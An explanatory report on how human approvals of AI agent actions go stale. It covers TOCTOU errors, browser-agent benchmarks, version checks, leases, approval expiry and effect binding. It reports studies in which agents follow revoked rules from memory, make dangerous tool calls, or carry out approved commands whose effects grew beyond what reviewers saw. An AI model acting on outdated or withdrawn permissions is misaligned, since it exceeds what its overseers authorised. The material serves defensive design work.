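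A request card could show when the agent read each fact, such as "orders read at 10:04, refund history at 10:05". A single time for the whole card would be misleading if the agent had read some facts much earlier. In another of Sun and colleagues' five cases, tests of a connection to an outside service had passed using stored responses, without contacting the service. If the display had shown the original time of each response, a reviewer could have seen that the "successful" check relied on old data.

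The argument for showing these times is strong, but the Magentic-UI experiments did not test this proposal. A recent time might reassure reviewers as the green ticks did, even though it doesn't show whether the agent read the right records. It would be worth testing whether people who see the times reject outdated requests more often or only feel more confident.

### Taking facts from system records

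The display can also get its facts directly from the system that holds them. A card that took its data from the shopping cart would have shown two added items, regardless of what the agent's log contained. For the same reason, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. This is also a proposal, and the third Magentic-UI study did not test it, because its checklist followed the agent's account.

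The closest measurements come from tests of AI monitors. Sun and colleagues sorted an agent's record into related activities and linked each one to the original evidence. With this structure, all eight models they tested found relevant passages in the coding sessions 3 to 12 percentage points more often. Finding more passages did not always help the models understand them, and one described the decision in question slightly less accurately.

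System records also leave out the agent's assumptions. The shop's database contains the 212 orders, but not the agent's assumption that batch 114 went on sale in March. Only the agent can supply its assumptions, so the card needs a separate list of them alongside the facts from the records. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies used and liked such lists, but the display that included one did not help them catch more wrong answers.

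### Refreshing before the decision

A reviewer could also request a new snapshot after reading and before deciding. In the earlier refund example, taking a new snapshot when the employee opened the request cut the risk of a relevant change from 22% to just under 10%. If the employee refreshed after reading instead, capture and display would take 20 s, checking the differences perhaps 5 s, and returning the decision 10 s. The snapshot would then be 35 s old when the decision arrived, and the risk would be about 6%.

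This calculation assumes the employee can take in the differences in 5 s, which is realistic only if the display highlights them. If the displayed facts changed without notice while the employee was reading, they might base the decision on a mixture of old and new information. The display should therefore stay unchanged until the employee asks for an update, then mark what has changed.

Like the capture times, this is a design proposal, and the calculation does not show how people would use it. Busy reviewers might skip an optional refresh, especially if *approval fatigue* has led them to click through requests. A compulsory refresh would add about 25 s to every review, and the employee would still miss any change in the 35 s before the decision takes effect.

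## Time-of-check to time-of-use errors in software and AI agents

Some time passes between a reviewer's last look at the screen and the action, however late the reviewer refreshes it. This gap, which computer-security researchers have studied since the 1970s, causes time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors, such as the double refund in the first example. The *check-to-use window* is the interval between reading a state and acting on it. An AI agent opens such a window every time it looks at a page and plans its next step. Human review adds a much longer window around it.

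### A file name that comes to mean another file

The classic example involves files on a shared computer. Suppose a program that can write to any file is saving a report for an employee called Ana. It checks whether Ana may change the file named "latest", and she may. Before the program opens the file, a scheduled job makes the name "latest" point to the company's price list. The program then opens "latest" and writes the report over the price list, which Ana has no right to change.

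Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, traced such errors to two conditions. First, a later step must rely on the result of an earlier one, with an interval between them. Second, someone or something else must be able to change what the program relies on during that interval. If nobody else can alter the folder that contains "latest", the interval does no harm. The refund request meets both conditions, because the review takes time and a colleague can change the account during the review.

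Bishop and Dilger considered people who cause such changes on purpose, but a slow computer can also cause this kind of error. In October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service AWS failed because of an outdated check. Several AWS processes apply plans that tell other computers where to find each service. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one process was so slow that its check was stale by the time it applied an old plan. Another process then deleted that plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for a widely used database in the affected region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

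### Stable references and atomic operations

One classic remedy is to use a reference that always points to the same thing. Unix, the operating system that Bishop and Dilger studied, has two ways to refer to a file. One is a path name, which the system looks up each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to different files. The other is a *file descriptor*, a number that the system assigns when a program opens a file. It stays attached to that file even if the path name later leads to a different one. In a refund system, "the customer at the top of the list" works like a path name and "customer 4821" works like a descriptor.

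Bishop and Dilger built a simple scanner for code that uses the same path name twice. It reported 24 suspicious intervals in the mail program sendmail, and a human analyst confirmed five. Version 8.7 fixed one of these by using the file descriptor instead of the path name. Bishop and Dilger also proved that no scanner can give the right answer for every possible program, so some human analysis or missed errors are unavoidable.

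A stable reference fixes which object the program uses, but the object can still change. Customer 4821 is still the same customer after a colleague issues the refund, but the agent could then issue it again. Preventing the second refund takes an *atomic operation*, which combines the check and the use in one step that nothing can interrupt. The refund agent could send the database a single instruction to pay $120 only if the order has no earlier refund. If the colleague's refund comes first, the database rejects the payment.

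A separate check just before the payment can fail completely. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared a separate check with one the database makes as part of the write. They used a real database and sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights, and timed each outside change to arrive exactly between the separate check and the write. With the separate check, 45.5% of the 3,520 decisions led to an unsafe write, the same share as with no check at all. Five of the eleven test conditions contained a harmful change, also 45.5%, so the separate check seems to have caught none of them. When the database made the check as part of the write, there were no unsafe writes.

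The 45.5% is not an estimate of how often such errors happen, because changes rarely arrive at the worst possible moment. The atomic check on an operation's safety conditions had a perfect result, but it covered only the conditions that Zheng and colleagues had written into it and missed all five additional hazards outside that list. Their benchmark also includes harmless changes, such as a new audit entry, which a check based only on version numbers can wrongly treat as harmful.

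### When the same action has a different target

Agents that operate a web browser have the same problem as the program with the file name. The agent looks at a page, works out what to do, and then acts on a page that may have changed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for the resulting error. The state of the page is s_c when the agent looks and s_u when it acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. An error occurs when

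s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A page can change between the time an agent chooses an action and the time it acts, so that the same action refers to something else. For example, an agent may decide to click on a lamp in a list of products. While it plans the click, an advertisement loads above the lamp and pushes it down, so the click lands on the advertisement. If the advertisement had loaded at the bottom of the page, the click would have reached the lamp even though the page had changed.

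The condition covers values as well as positions. Suppose the user has told the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. The "Buy" button has not changed or moved, but clicking it now commits the user to paying $700.

Some outdated actions fit this condition less well. A login code that expires after 30 s is still the same code, and the agent types it into the same box. The second $120 refund also goes to the intended customer in the intended amount. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines a stale action more broadly, as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it is executed. This definition includes the expired code and excludes actions that were wrong from the start. It is closer to what matters for approvals, provided that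 "valid" also covers facts that are not on the screen, such as the colleague's refund.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to measure how often browser agents make these errors when a page changes between the agent's check and its action. It has nine artificial cases, in which the page changes on a fixed schedule, and five cases on real websites. They tested ten popular open-source agents.

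| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A late advertisement takes the place of the item the agent wants to buy | 5 | 7 of 10, in every case |
| Data | A price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 7 | 10 of 10, in every case |
| Expiry | A one-time code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10, in both cases |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use avoided all the layout errors. They select a button by its identity in the page's code, so the action reaches the right button even if it has moved, or fails if the button is gone. The other seven click on a point on the screen. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's code, but this did not help because it still clicks by position.

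The pattern matches what Bishop and Dilger found for files. Selecting a button by its identity gives the agent a stable reference, which keeps it from clicking the wrong button but not from paying the wrong price. The results show what happens when a page changes between the agent's observation and its click, but not how often this happens in everyday use, because the artificial pages changed on schedule and the researchers chose the real sites for their changing content.

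How often these errors occur depends partly on how long the agent takes to act on what it has observed. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 s from observation to action on ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 s. If a relevant change occurs every 600 s on average, the chance of one during a 6.5 s window is about 1% per action. Over 100 actions, the chance of at least one such change in a window is about 66%.

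### Checking the page just before the click

The browser offers no way for an outside agent to check the page and click in one atomic operation. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried a check immediately before each action instead. While the agent plans, monitors in the browser record changes to the page's content and layout. Just before the click, the software checks these records and, if it finds any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the agent clicks.

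They added this check to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the error at least once in every case without the check, and never with it. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect, because it still chose its action from an old view of the page.

The check added less than 0.05 s to each step and left a window of about 0.13 s before the click. That window is about 77 times shorter than a planning time of 10 s. If one relevant change occurs every 600 s, the risk per action falls from 1.7% to 0.02%.

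The main drawback is probably false alarms. The monitors ignore some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but an advertisement that refreshes or a moving widget can still cancel an action. Jiang and colleagues measured errors and added time, but not how often harmless changes stopped the agent. If the monitors detect a change every 10 s on average and the agent plans for 10 s, the check will cancel about 63% of its actions. Each cancellation alerts the user, who may soon stop reading the alerts. Even a correct cancellation can leave the task unfinished. If a login code expires while the agent is planning, cancelling the submission still leaves the user logged out.

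Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could support an atomic operation. The agent would submit its click with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. This would close the remaining 0.13 s gap for the conditions the agent submits, but browser makers would have to add the feature.

### Starting again can make things worse

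In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested three ways for an agent to respond when it discovers a change: carrying out the original action, running the model again on a new picture, and updating only the outdated detail. One task was to click on a moving balloon. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, succeeded in every trial when the balloon paused until the agent acted. The agent failed in every trial when the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels per second, even though each click arrived before the deadline.

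The table shows successes out of 100 trials with the same model.

| Change on the screen | Original action | Model runs again | Detail updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added up to 6.1 s, and at 2 pixels per second the balloon moved far enough in that time to turn a successful click into a miss. Updating the click position instead took about a thousandth of a second, so the balloon hardly moved. The operator steering a gripper through a delay had a similar problem, because each correction relied on an outdated picture. Looking again before another equally long delay works only if the scene stays still during that delay.

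The quick update works only when the goal stays the same. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the agent was planning, so the agent had to reconsider the trade itself. The updates were also specific to each task, and Chen and Wang leave a general method to future work.

Automatic updates are even riskier when a person has approved the action. If a person approves a click on a moving balloon, the agent can follow the balloon without asking again. But if a person approves a ticket at $500 and the price rises to $700, the agent should not buy it without asking again, because the price may have been the reason for the approval. Somebody has to decide in advance which details the agent may update on its own and which require a new approval.

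Chen and Wang also distinguish four ways timing can make an action fail, and each has a counterpart in human review. The relevant evidence may disappear before the agent sees it. The agent may use an old picture although a newer one is available. The situation may change after the agent has chosen its action, or the action may arrive after the deadline. A better display could help a reviewer who is looking at an old picture, but it can't help with a change that happens after the reviewer clicks "Approve".

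### Gaps between one tool call and the next

Many agents use tools such as email or banking software instead of a screen. They may read something with one tool call and rely on it in a later one. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the gaps between calls with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work that each need at least two tool calls. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and judged that 56 of the 66 tasks could go wrong if something changed between calls.

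Lilienthal and Hong tested three defenses with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in GPT-4o's plans. They think the monitor did badly because it used only the tool descriptions, whereas they also considered the user's request in their own judgments.

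The third defense merges two tool calls into one, which removes the model's reasoning step between them. With all three defenses, the average window shrank from 1.77 s to 0.08 s, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of 66 runs.

Lilienthal and Hong judged 55 of the 66 plans to be vulnerable but reported only 12% of the runs as vulnerable, and they do not explain the difference. The 12% may include only vulnerabilities that the automatic monitor detected, since a monitor that finds 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would report about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% is weak evidence of how many vulnerable runs remained.

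The shorter window is more convincing evidence because the researchers timed it directly. But merging calls works only if a fixed rule can connect them. A merged tool can check for an earlier refund and then pay, but if the decision depends on whether a refund would be fair, the model has to read the customer's complaint and judge that before the payment is made.

### Agents that overlook elapsed time

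An agent could also protect itself by checking again whenever its information might be old, but to do that it has to account for how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using conversations written for 76 scenarios that ranged from stock prices to archive records. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from the earlier result or use the tool again.

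Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one choice. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always used the tool would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

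The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. The timestamps made most models use tools more often, whether or not people thought the old answer was good enough. Cheng and colleagues also read the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, and fewer than 4% of the passages mentioned a timestamp.

The models used tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they estimated the age of information partly from the number of messages after it. Message count would be a poor guide for approvals, because a request and its answer can be adjacent messages even if the reviewer took all night to reply. The agent may then continue as if no time had passed.

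A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Additional training greatly improved the small open models the researchers tried it on. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a weak guide to the best agents of late 2026. The scores also measure agreement with people's preferences rather than actual errors. Still, the software around the agent can compare two timestamps reliably, so there is little reason to leave this comparison to the model.

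### The longer window around the agent's own

Human review creates its own check-to-use window, which starts when the agent captures the snapshot and ends when the approved action takes effect. The agent's last look, planning and click all happen within this window. The timeline below follows the refund from the first example, but the agent now pays it through a web page and needs 6.5 s to find and click the right button.

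| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent reads the refund history and finds no earlier refund |
| 20 s | The request appears in the review system |
| 70 s | A colleague refunds the order by hand |
| 110 s | The employee opens the request |
| 140 s | The employee approves it |
| 150 s | The approval arrives, and the agent looks at the payment page |
| 156.5 s | The agent clicks "Pay" |

Suppose the agent uses the check that worked in all 14 DynWeb cases. The monitors start at 150 s and find no change by 156.5 s, so the payment goes ahead. The check worked as intended, but the colleague had issued the refund 80 s before it started. The amount and the customer's card shown on the payment page have not changed.

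If a relevant change occurs every 600 s, the risk over the full 156.5 s is about 23%. Reducing the agent's window from 6.5 s to 0.13 s lowers the risk to about 22%. If the wait for a human were 2.2 hours, the median for reviewed pull requests, the agent's 6.5 s would be less than a thousandth of the total.

The monitors could start earlier, when the agent takes the snapshot, and run throughout the review. But they record only changes to the open page, so they would miss the colleague's refund unless the page updated itself. They would also cancel many good approvals. If the page registered an average of one harmless change a minute, about 92% of approvals would be cancelled during a 150 s wait.

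Saving the approved tool call, as the system in *Agent-First Tool API* does, gives the agent a stable reference to what the person approved, but it does not close the longer window either. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice number and amount are still correct, but the payment should not go out. The system the paper proposes ties the approval to the expected result and the state at the time of approval, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

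*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that an approval can be "authentic yet stale". A digital signature can establish who approved a payment and that nobody has altered the request, but not that the vendor is still in good standing. The paper proposes *revalidation*, which means rechecking the conditions of an approval immediately before execution, including whether the approver still has the authority to approve and whether the agent has already used the approval. Shraga and colleagues likewise argue that every approval needs an explicit rule for what must be true when the action takes place, and a fallback if it isn't.

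To cover the longer window, revalidation has to compare the current state with the snapshot the reviewer judged, not with the agent's latest view of the page. In the refund example, the system would reread the refund history when it issues the payment, ideally in the same atomic operation. It can recheck only conditions that someone has recorded. If the employee approved the refund because the customer had promised to return the broken lamp, and nobody recorded that promise, no check will detect that the customer has decided to keep it.

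## Version checks, locks and expiry dates for approvals

An approval stays valid through a delay if nobody can change the facts behind it. If the facts can change, the system can check for changes before it acts, or let the approval expire before too many changes build up. Databases and file servers have used these methods for decades, but mostly for delays much shorter than a human review.

### Locking the record during review

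A *lock* prevents others from changing a record until its holder releases it. If the refund agent locks the order when reading it, the colleague on the phone can't refund it too, and the approval will still be correct 150 s later. But the colleague also can't correct the delivery address or cancel the order. If the employee goes home without answering, the order stays locked overnight.

Locking something that many requests share delays more work. If each refund locks the team's daily budget for 150 s, the team can issue at most 24 refunds an hour. If answers take 20 minutes, it can issue at most three. Two agents can also block each other. Suppose one has locked the order and needs the budget, while the other has locked the budget and needs the order. Neither can continue until something breaks this *deadlock*, for instance by cancelling one of the requests.

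Many locks are also unnecessary. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) considers two equally fast programs that each use one randomly chosen record at a time. With 10,000 records, the programs would need a lock about once in 10,000 transactions, if at all. Conflicts are more common in human review because it takes longer, but in the refund example, 78% of approvals still involve no relevant change.

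A lock works only in systems that enforce it. The shop can lock its own record of the order, but it can't stop the customer's bank from reversing the payment.

### Checking the version before acting

Kung and Robinson proposed letting programs work without locks and checking for conflicts at the end. This method, *optimistic concurrency control*, relies on conflicts being rare. For an approval, the check can use a version number that goes up whenever the order changes:

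1. The agent reads the order at version 7 and prepares the refund without paying it.
2. The employee approves the refund on the basis of version 7.
3. When the approval arrives, the database compares version 7 with the order's current version.
4. If they match, the database issues the refund and raises the version to 8. If they differ, it refuses, and the agent has to read the order again.

In the double refund, the colleague's payment would have raised the version to 8 during the review, so the database would have refused the second payment. The agent would then have reread the order, found the first refund and had no reason to ask for another.

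The comparison and the payment must form one atomic operation. In Kung and Robinson's simplest design, no other transaction can write during these steps. The design also keeps a list of everything a transaction has read and rejects the transaction if another one has since written to anything on the list.

For an approval, the list has to include everything the reviewer relied on. In Peng's example, two transfers share a daily limit, so the list needs the team's total as well as the first account.

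### When changes keep cancelling approvals

A version check lets other people keep working, but it can waste the reviewer's effort. If relevant changes arrive at rate λ and each attempt takes T seconds, the chance that an approval is still valid at the end of an attempt is e^(−λT), so getting one through takes e^(λT) attempts on average. The table shows the effect when every attempt takes 150 s.

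| Average time between relevant changes | Chance that an approval survives | Average number of reviews | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s | 78% | 1.3 | 3.2 min |
| 150 s | 37% | 2.7 | 6.8 min |
| 60 s | 8% | 12 | 30 min |
| 30 s | 0.7% | 148 | 6.2 hours |

Repeated reviews can also overload a manageable queue. In the earlier queue with 20 requests an hour, the reviewer could clear 30 an hour, and something relevant changed before the reviewer answered 38% of requests. If a version check sent those requests back and they failed again at the same rate, the reviewer would face about 32 reviews an hour. The queue would keep growing, and the longer waits would make more approvals fail.

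Kung and Robinson suggest counting a transaction's failures and, if it keeps failing, giving it one more attempt while the rest of the database is effectively locked. Human review takes too long for that to be practical, but the shop could lock just the order. If it took a new snapshot and locked the order when the employee opened the request, the lock would last about 60 s instead of 150 s.

The check can also ignore changes that don't matter. If the whole order had a single version number, correcting a phone number would cancel the refund. In *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a discussion among software developers, one participant recommends that each step declare which facts it depends on.

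### Locks that expire

A *lease* limits how long an absent reviewer can block everyone else. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer might receive a 10-second lease with its copy. During that time, it can use the copy without checking with the server, and nobody can change the original without its approval. If the computer crashes, other people's changes wait only until the lease runs out.

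For the refund, the agent could take a five-minute lease on the order. If the employee has gone home, the order becomes available again when the lease expires, and the agent has to start over with a new snapshot.

The holder of a lease can safely use it for less time than the server grants. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for differences between clocks. If a 10 s lease takes 2 s to arrive and the clocks may differ by 1 s, the holder can safely rely on it for 7 s. A slow clock on the holder's computer is dangerous because the holder may keep using the lease after it has expired on the server.

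Short leases worked well for files in Gray and Cheriton's model, where a 10 s lease brought the server's load within 5% of the load with an unlimited lease. But those files changed rarely and programs read them often, so we can't use 10 s as a guide to how long a human approval should last.

### How long an approval can last

Many approvals have an expiry date but no lock, so the facts can change before the approval expires. Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the internet's Domain Name System, where computers keep a copy of an address for a set time, during which the original may change. The remaining risk depends on how long such an approval lasts.

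Suppose relevant changes arrive at rate λ, and the shop tolerates a chance ε that an approval is out of date. By the earlier formula for an outdated snapshot, the chance of a change within a lifetime of L seconds is 1 − e^(−λL). Setting this equal to ε and solving for L gives

L = −ln(1 − ε)/λ.

For small ε, the result is close to ε/λ, so a team that tolerates a 1% risk can let approvals last about 1% of the average time between changes.

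| Average time between relevant changes | Lifetime at 1% risk | Lifetime at 5% risk | Lifetime at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| 10 minutes | 6 s | 31 s | 63 s |
| 1 day | 14 min | 74 min | 2.5 hours |
| 30 days | 7 hours | 37 hours | 3 days |

Expiry alone can't protect a state that changes every few minutes. With one change every 10 minutes and a 1% tolerance, an approval can last about 6 s. In the refund example, capturing and displaying the snapshot alone takes 20 s, so the request would expire before it reached the screen. The full 150 s would fit within that tolerance only if relevant changes were about four hours apart on average.

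An approval's lifetime, 31 s at a 5% tolerance, has to start when the agent captures the snapshot, not when the employee clicks "Approve". If the shop counted from the click, the approval would reach the agent after 10 s and pass the check, even though the snapshot would be 150 s old and the risk 22%. The approval would also pass if the request had waited overnight.

An expiry date is more useful alongside a version check. It can limit how long an approval depends on facts that no database tracks, such as a customer's promise to return a broken lamp. It also stops an agent from using an approval that everyone has forgotten. The lifetime formula assumes a constant rate of change, so a shop would need shorter lifetimes for its busier accounts.

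### Saved plans and code reviews

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other computing resources, can reject a plan that has gone out of date. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* describes a two-step procedure in which Terraform saves a plan for a person to inspect and then carries it out. The saved plan specifies the final actions, so Terraform doesn't choose different ones after the review.

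Terraform uses a version check to detect changes. According to a reply in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each snapshot of Terraform's records has a serial number, and a saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it was based on. Before carrying out the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest one and stops if they differ. It also checks that both snapshots belong to the same series.

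The check can reject a plan even if nothing important has changed, and the error does not show what changed. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user whose plan was a few days old asked how to find out. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, so the suggested workaround was to make a new plan, save both as text and compare the files. Without that comparison, a reviewer would have to read the new plan from the beginning.

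The serial number also covers only Terraform's own records. According to HashiCorp, if someone changes a server outside Terraform, Terraform detects the difference on its next run. Until then the serial number stays the same, so a plan can pass the check even though the server it describes has changed.

GitHub has an optional code-review setting that cancels outdated approvals. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, it records the set of changes the reviewer approved. If that set later changes, for instance because the author adds code, GitHub dismisses the approval and somebody has to approve the work again. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the work enters the main version.

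GitHub later tightened these rules. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that the setting would also dismiss an approval if the *merge base*, the last version shared by the proposal and the main code, changed after the review. An approval would also count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

Repeated approval is a burden here too. For complex proposals that need many reviews, GitHub offers a compromise in which old approvals remain valid, but someone other than the last contributor has to approve the latest version. GitHub still recommends dismissing old approvals if maintainers are worried about people slipping in unapproved code.

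Approved code can also stop working when other code changes, for example when another developer renames a function it calls. GitHub's *merge queue* can catch this by automatically testing each proposal together with the latest main version and the proposals ahead of it. The human approval stands, which saves the reviewer work, but the queue only catches problems that the tests cover.

### What agent frameworks check after a pause

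Agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, make it easy to pause for approval and resume much later. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes waits that can last months or longer. If a relevant fact changes once a month on average, an approval that arrives after three months has a 95% chance of being out of date.

When a run resumes, frameworks mostly check the saved run and the reviewer's answer. LangChain's framework LangGraph saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for the reviewer's answer, according to the company's *Interrupts*. When the answer arrives, it reloads the saved state and can check that the answer has the right form, such as a yes or a no.

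It also runs the interrupted step again from the beginning. If that step reads the refund history before asking for approval, it will read the latest history when it resumes, but the employee's approval was based on the old version. The developer has to write the code that compares the two versions.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar process, in which an application saves the paused run, records the decision and continues the same run later. It advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. For cybersecurity work, it recommends blocking the action if the review times out.

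*Human-in-the-loop*, OpenAI's documentation for its agent framework, describes approvals that each apply to one tool call. A reviewer can also approve all calls to the same tool for the rest of the run, and that permission remains in force after the application saves and reloads the run. If approvals may take a while, OpenAI recommends saving a version marker for the agent's definition or the framework. The marker can show that the agent's software has changed, but not that a customer's account has.

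Some newer protocols let requests expire. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces in which requests have an optional expiry time. Answering after that time produces an error.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, now lets a tool request human input without keeping a connection open. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that tries to run a script on a company's main database to delete old user data. The tool issues a signed token containing the database name, the script name and the time. When the answer comes back, the tool does not run the script if the token is more than five minutes old or the names don't match.

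Caldeira's clock starts when the tool requests approval, so the five minutes include the time the reviewer takes to answer. But if a relevant change happens every 10 minutes on average, the chance of one within five minutes would still be 39%. The token also contains the script's name but not its contents, so the name still matches if someone edits the script during the review. Path names have the same weakness.

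A participant in the developers' discussion warns that Temporal, a system for running long workflows, can store the result of a permission check and reuse it when the workflow resumes, so an outdated authorization can be treated as current.

### Withdrawing a permission

An approval can also become invalid because someone withdraws it or changes the rule behind it. The withdrawal then has to reach the agent, or the system that carries out its actions. A lease helps if the connection fails, because the permission expires unless the agent renews it. If the agent has to renew every five minutes, a manager who stops the renewals knows the permission will end within about five minutes. A permission to use a tool for the rest of a run does not end this way unless the developer adds a time limit.

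Agents with long-term memory can keep following a rule after someone has withdrawn it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents between tasks. They stored a withdrawn rule and its replacement, then gave an agent a decision to make. In one case, the old rule allowed new software to be released with one reviewer, and the new rule prohibited this.

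Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it. One, Graphiti, still gave agents a withdrawn rule by default and ranked it above its replacement. Another, mem0, did the same with its usual filter switched off. The agents saw only the text of both rules, with nothing to show which was current. Across nine scenarios and nine models, they chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials.

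In a separate experiment with Graphiti, Shen and colleagues gave agents simulated tools, including one for running commands on a computer. The table shows both experiments.

| Protection | Unsafe decisions | Runs with a dangerous tool call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 17.2% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated rules | 37.2% | Not tested |
| Filter that blocks the agent's chosen action if it breaks current rules | 18.1% | Not tested |
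| Filter that removes withdrawn rules before the agent reads them | 0% | 2.2% |
| Guard at the tool that refuses dangerous commands | Not tested | 17.2% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that protection has to come before the agent reads its memory to be effective. Their results strongly support filtering the memory, but they are weak evidence against guards at the tool. The guard in the experiment refused only certain dangerous commands, which happened in 9 of 360 runs. It never checked whether the current rules allowed an action. A tool that looked up the current rule before acting would probably have stopped more of the dangerous calls. It could also detect that someone had withdrawn a rule after the agent read its memory, which a filter on reading cannot do.

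The memory filter works only if the system has recorded that the old rule was withdrawn. When the researchers described the rule change in ordinary text instead of marking the old rule themselves, Graphiti recorded the withdrawal in four of nine scenarios. Another system, Zep, recorded it in six but did not report to applications which rules it had marked. The other three systems did not record it in any scenario.

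A second opinion from an agent with the same memory is also of little use. In one test, a reviewing agent answered its own question about the rules without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewing agent chose it too in 96% of cases. Filtering the memory for both agents eliminated the unsafe choices.

Even a good filter can miss conclusions an agent has already drawn from the old rule. In another test, agents that had chosen the unsafe action saved their decision as a new record. Later agents chose the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs despite the filter, because nothing marked the saved decision as outdated. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal processing, which discarded most of these records, the rate was 8 to 13%. To withdraw a permission completely, a company would also have to find the saved decisions and pending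 requests that depend on it.

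## Approving the effect of an action instead of the command

A version check stops an action whenever the record behind it has changed, even if the action would still do what the reviewer expected. *Effect binding* ties an approval to the changes an action will make instead of to the command that requests them, so the action can go ahead as long as those changes stay within what the reviewer approved.

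Suppose an online service asks an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent proposes to delete every account with no login for 365 days. The reviewer sees that 40 accounts match and approves. By the time the command runs that night, 15 more accounts have passed the 365-day mark, because a promotion a year earlier had brought in customers who never came back. The agent runs exactly the command the reviewer approved and deletes 55 accounts.

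### How an unchanged command gets a new effect

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) calls this failure *stale consent* and lists several ways it can happen. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What moves | Approved command | What happens before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| An alias | Email the price list to "sales-team" | Someone adds an outside contractor to the mailing list |
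| The result of a query | Delete accounts with no login for 365 days | More accounts match |
| A default value | Refund order 5512, with no amount given | The default is the order's full value, and the customer adds a $60 item |
| A pointer | Send the customer the "latest" contract | A colleague saves a new draft |
| Other state | Delete the folder "old drafts" | Someone moves a current contract into the folder |

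In every row, a reviewer who compared the command before and after the delay would find no difference.

The problem is worse when an agent receives only a broad goal. Teaching slides from UT Austin show a program that gives an agent access to a live system and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent decides whose grades to change, the new values and the recipients while it is running, so nobody can approve them beforehand. In the slides' alternative, the program first prepares the exact changes. A person then approves a digest of them, which is a short code that depends on their content, and the program checks whether anything has changed before it executes.

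### What an approval can cover

The result of the account deletion depends on what the system ties the approval to. In the last column, two customers have logged in since the review, so 38 of the original 40 accounts still match.

| Approval tied to | What the reviewer approves | If 55 accounts match | If 38 of the 40 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Anything the agent does until the session ends | Deletes 55 | Deletes 38 |
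| Tool | Any use of the deletion tool | Deletes 55 | Deletes 38 |
| Arguments | Deletion of accounts with "no login for 365 days" | Deletes 55 | Deletes 38 |
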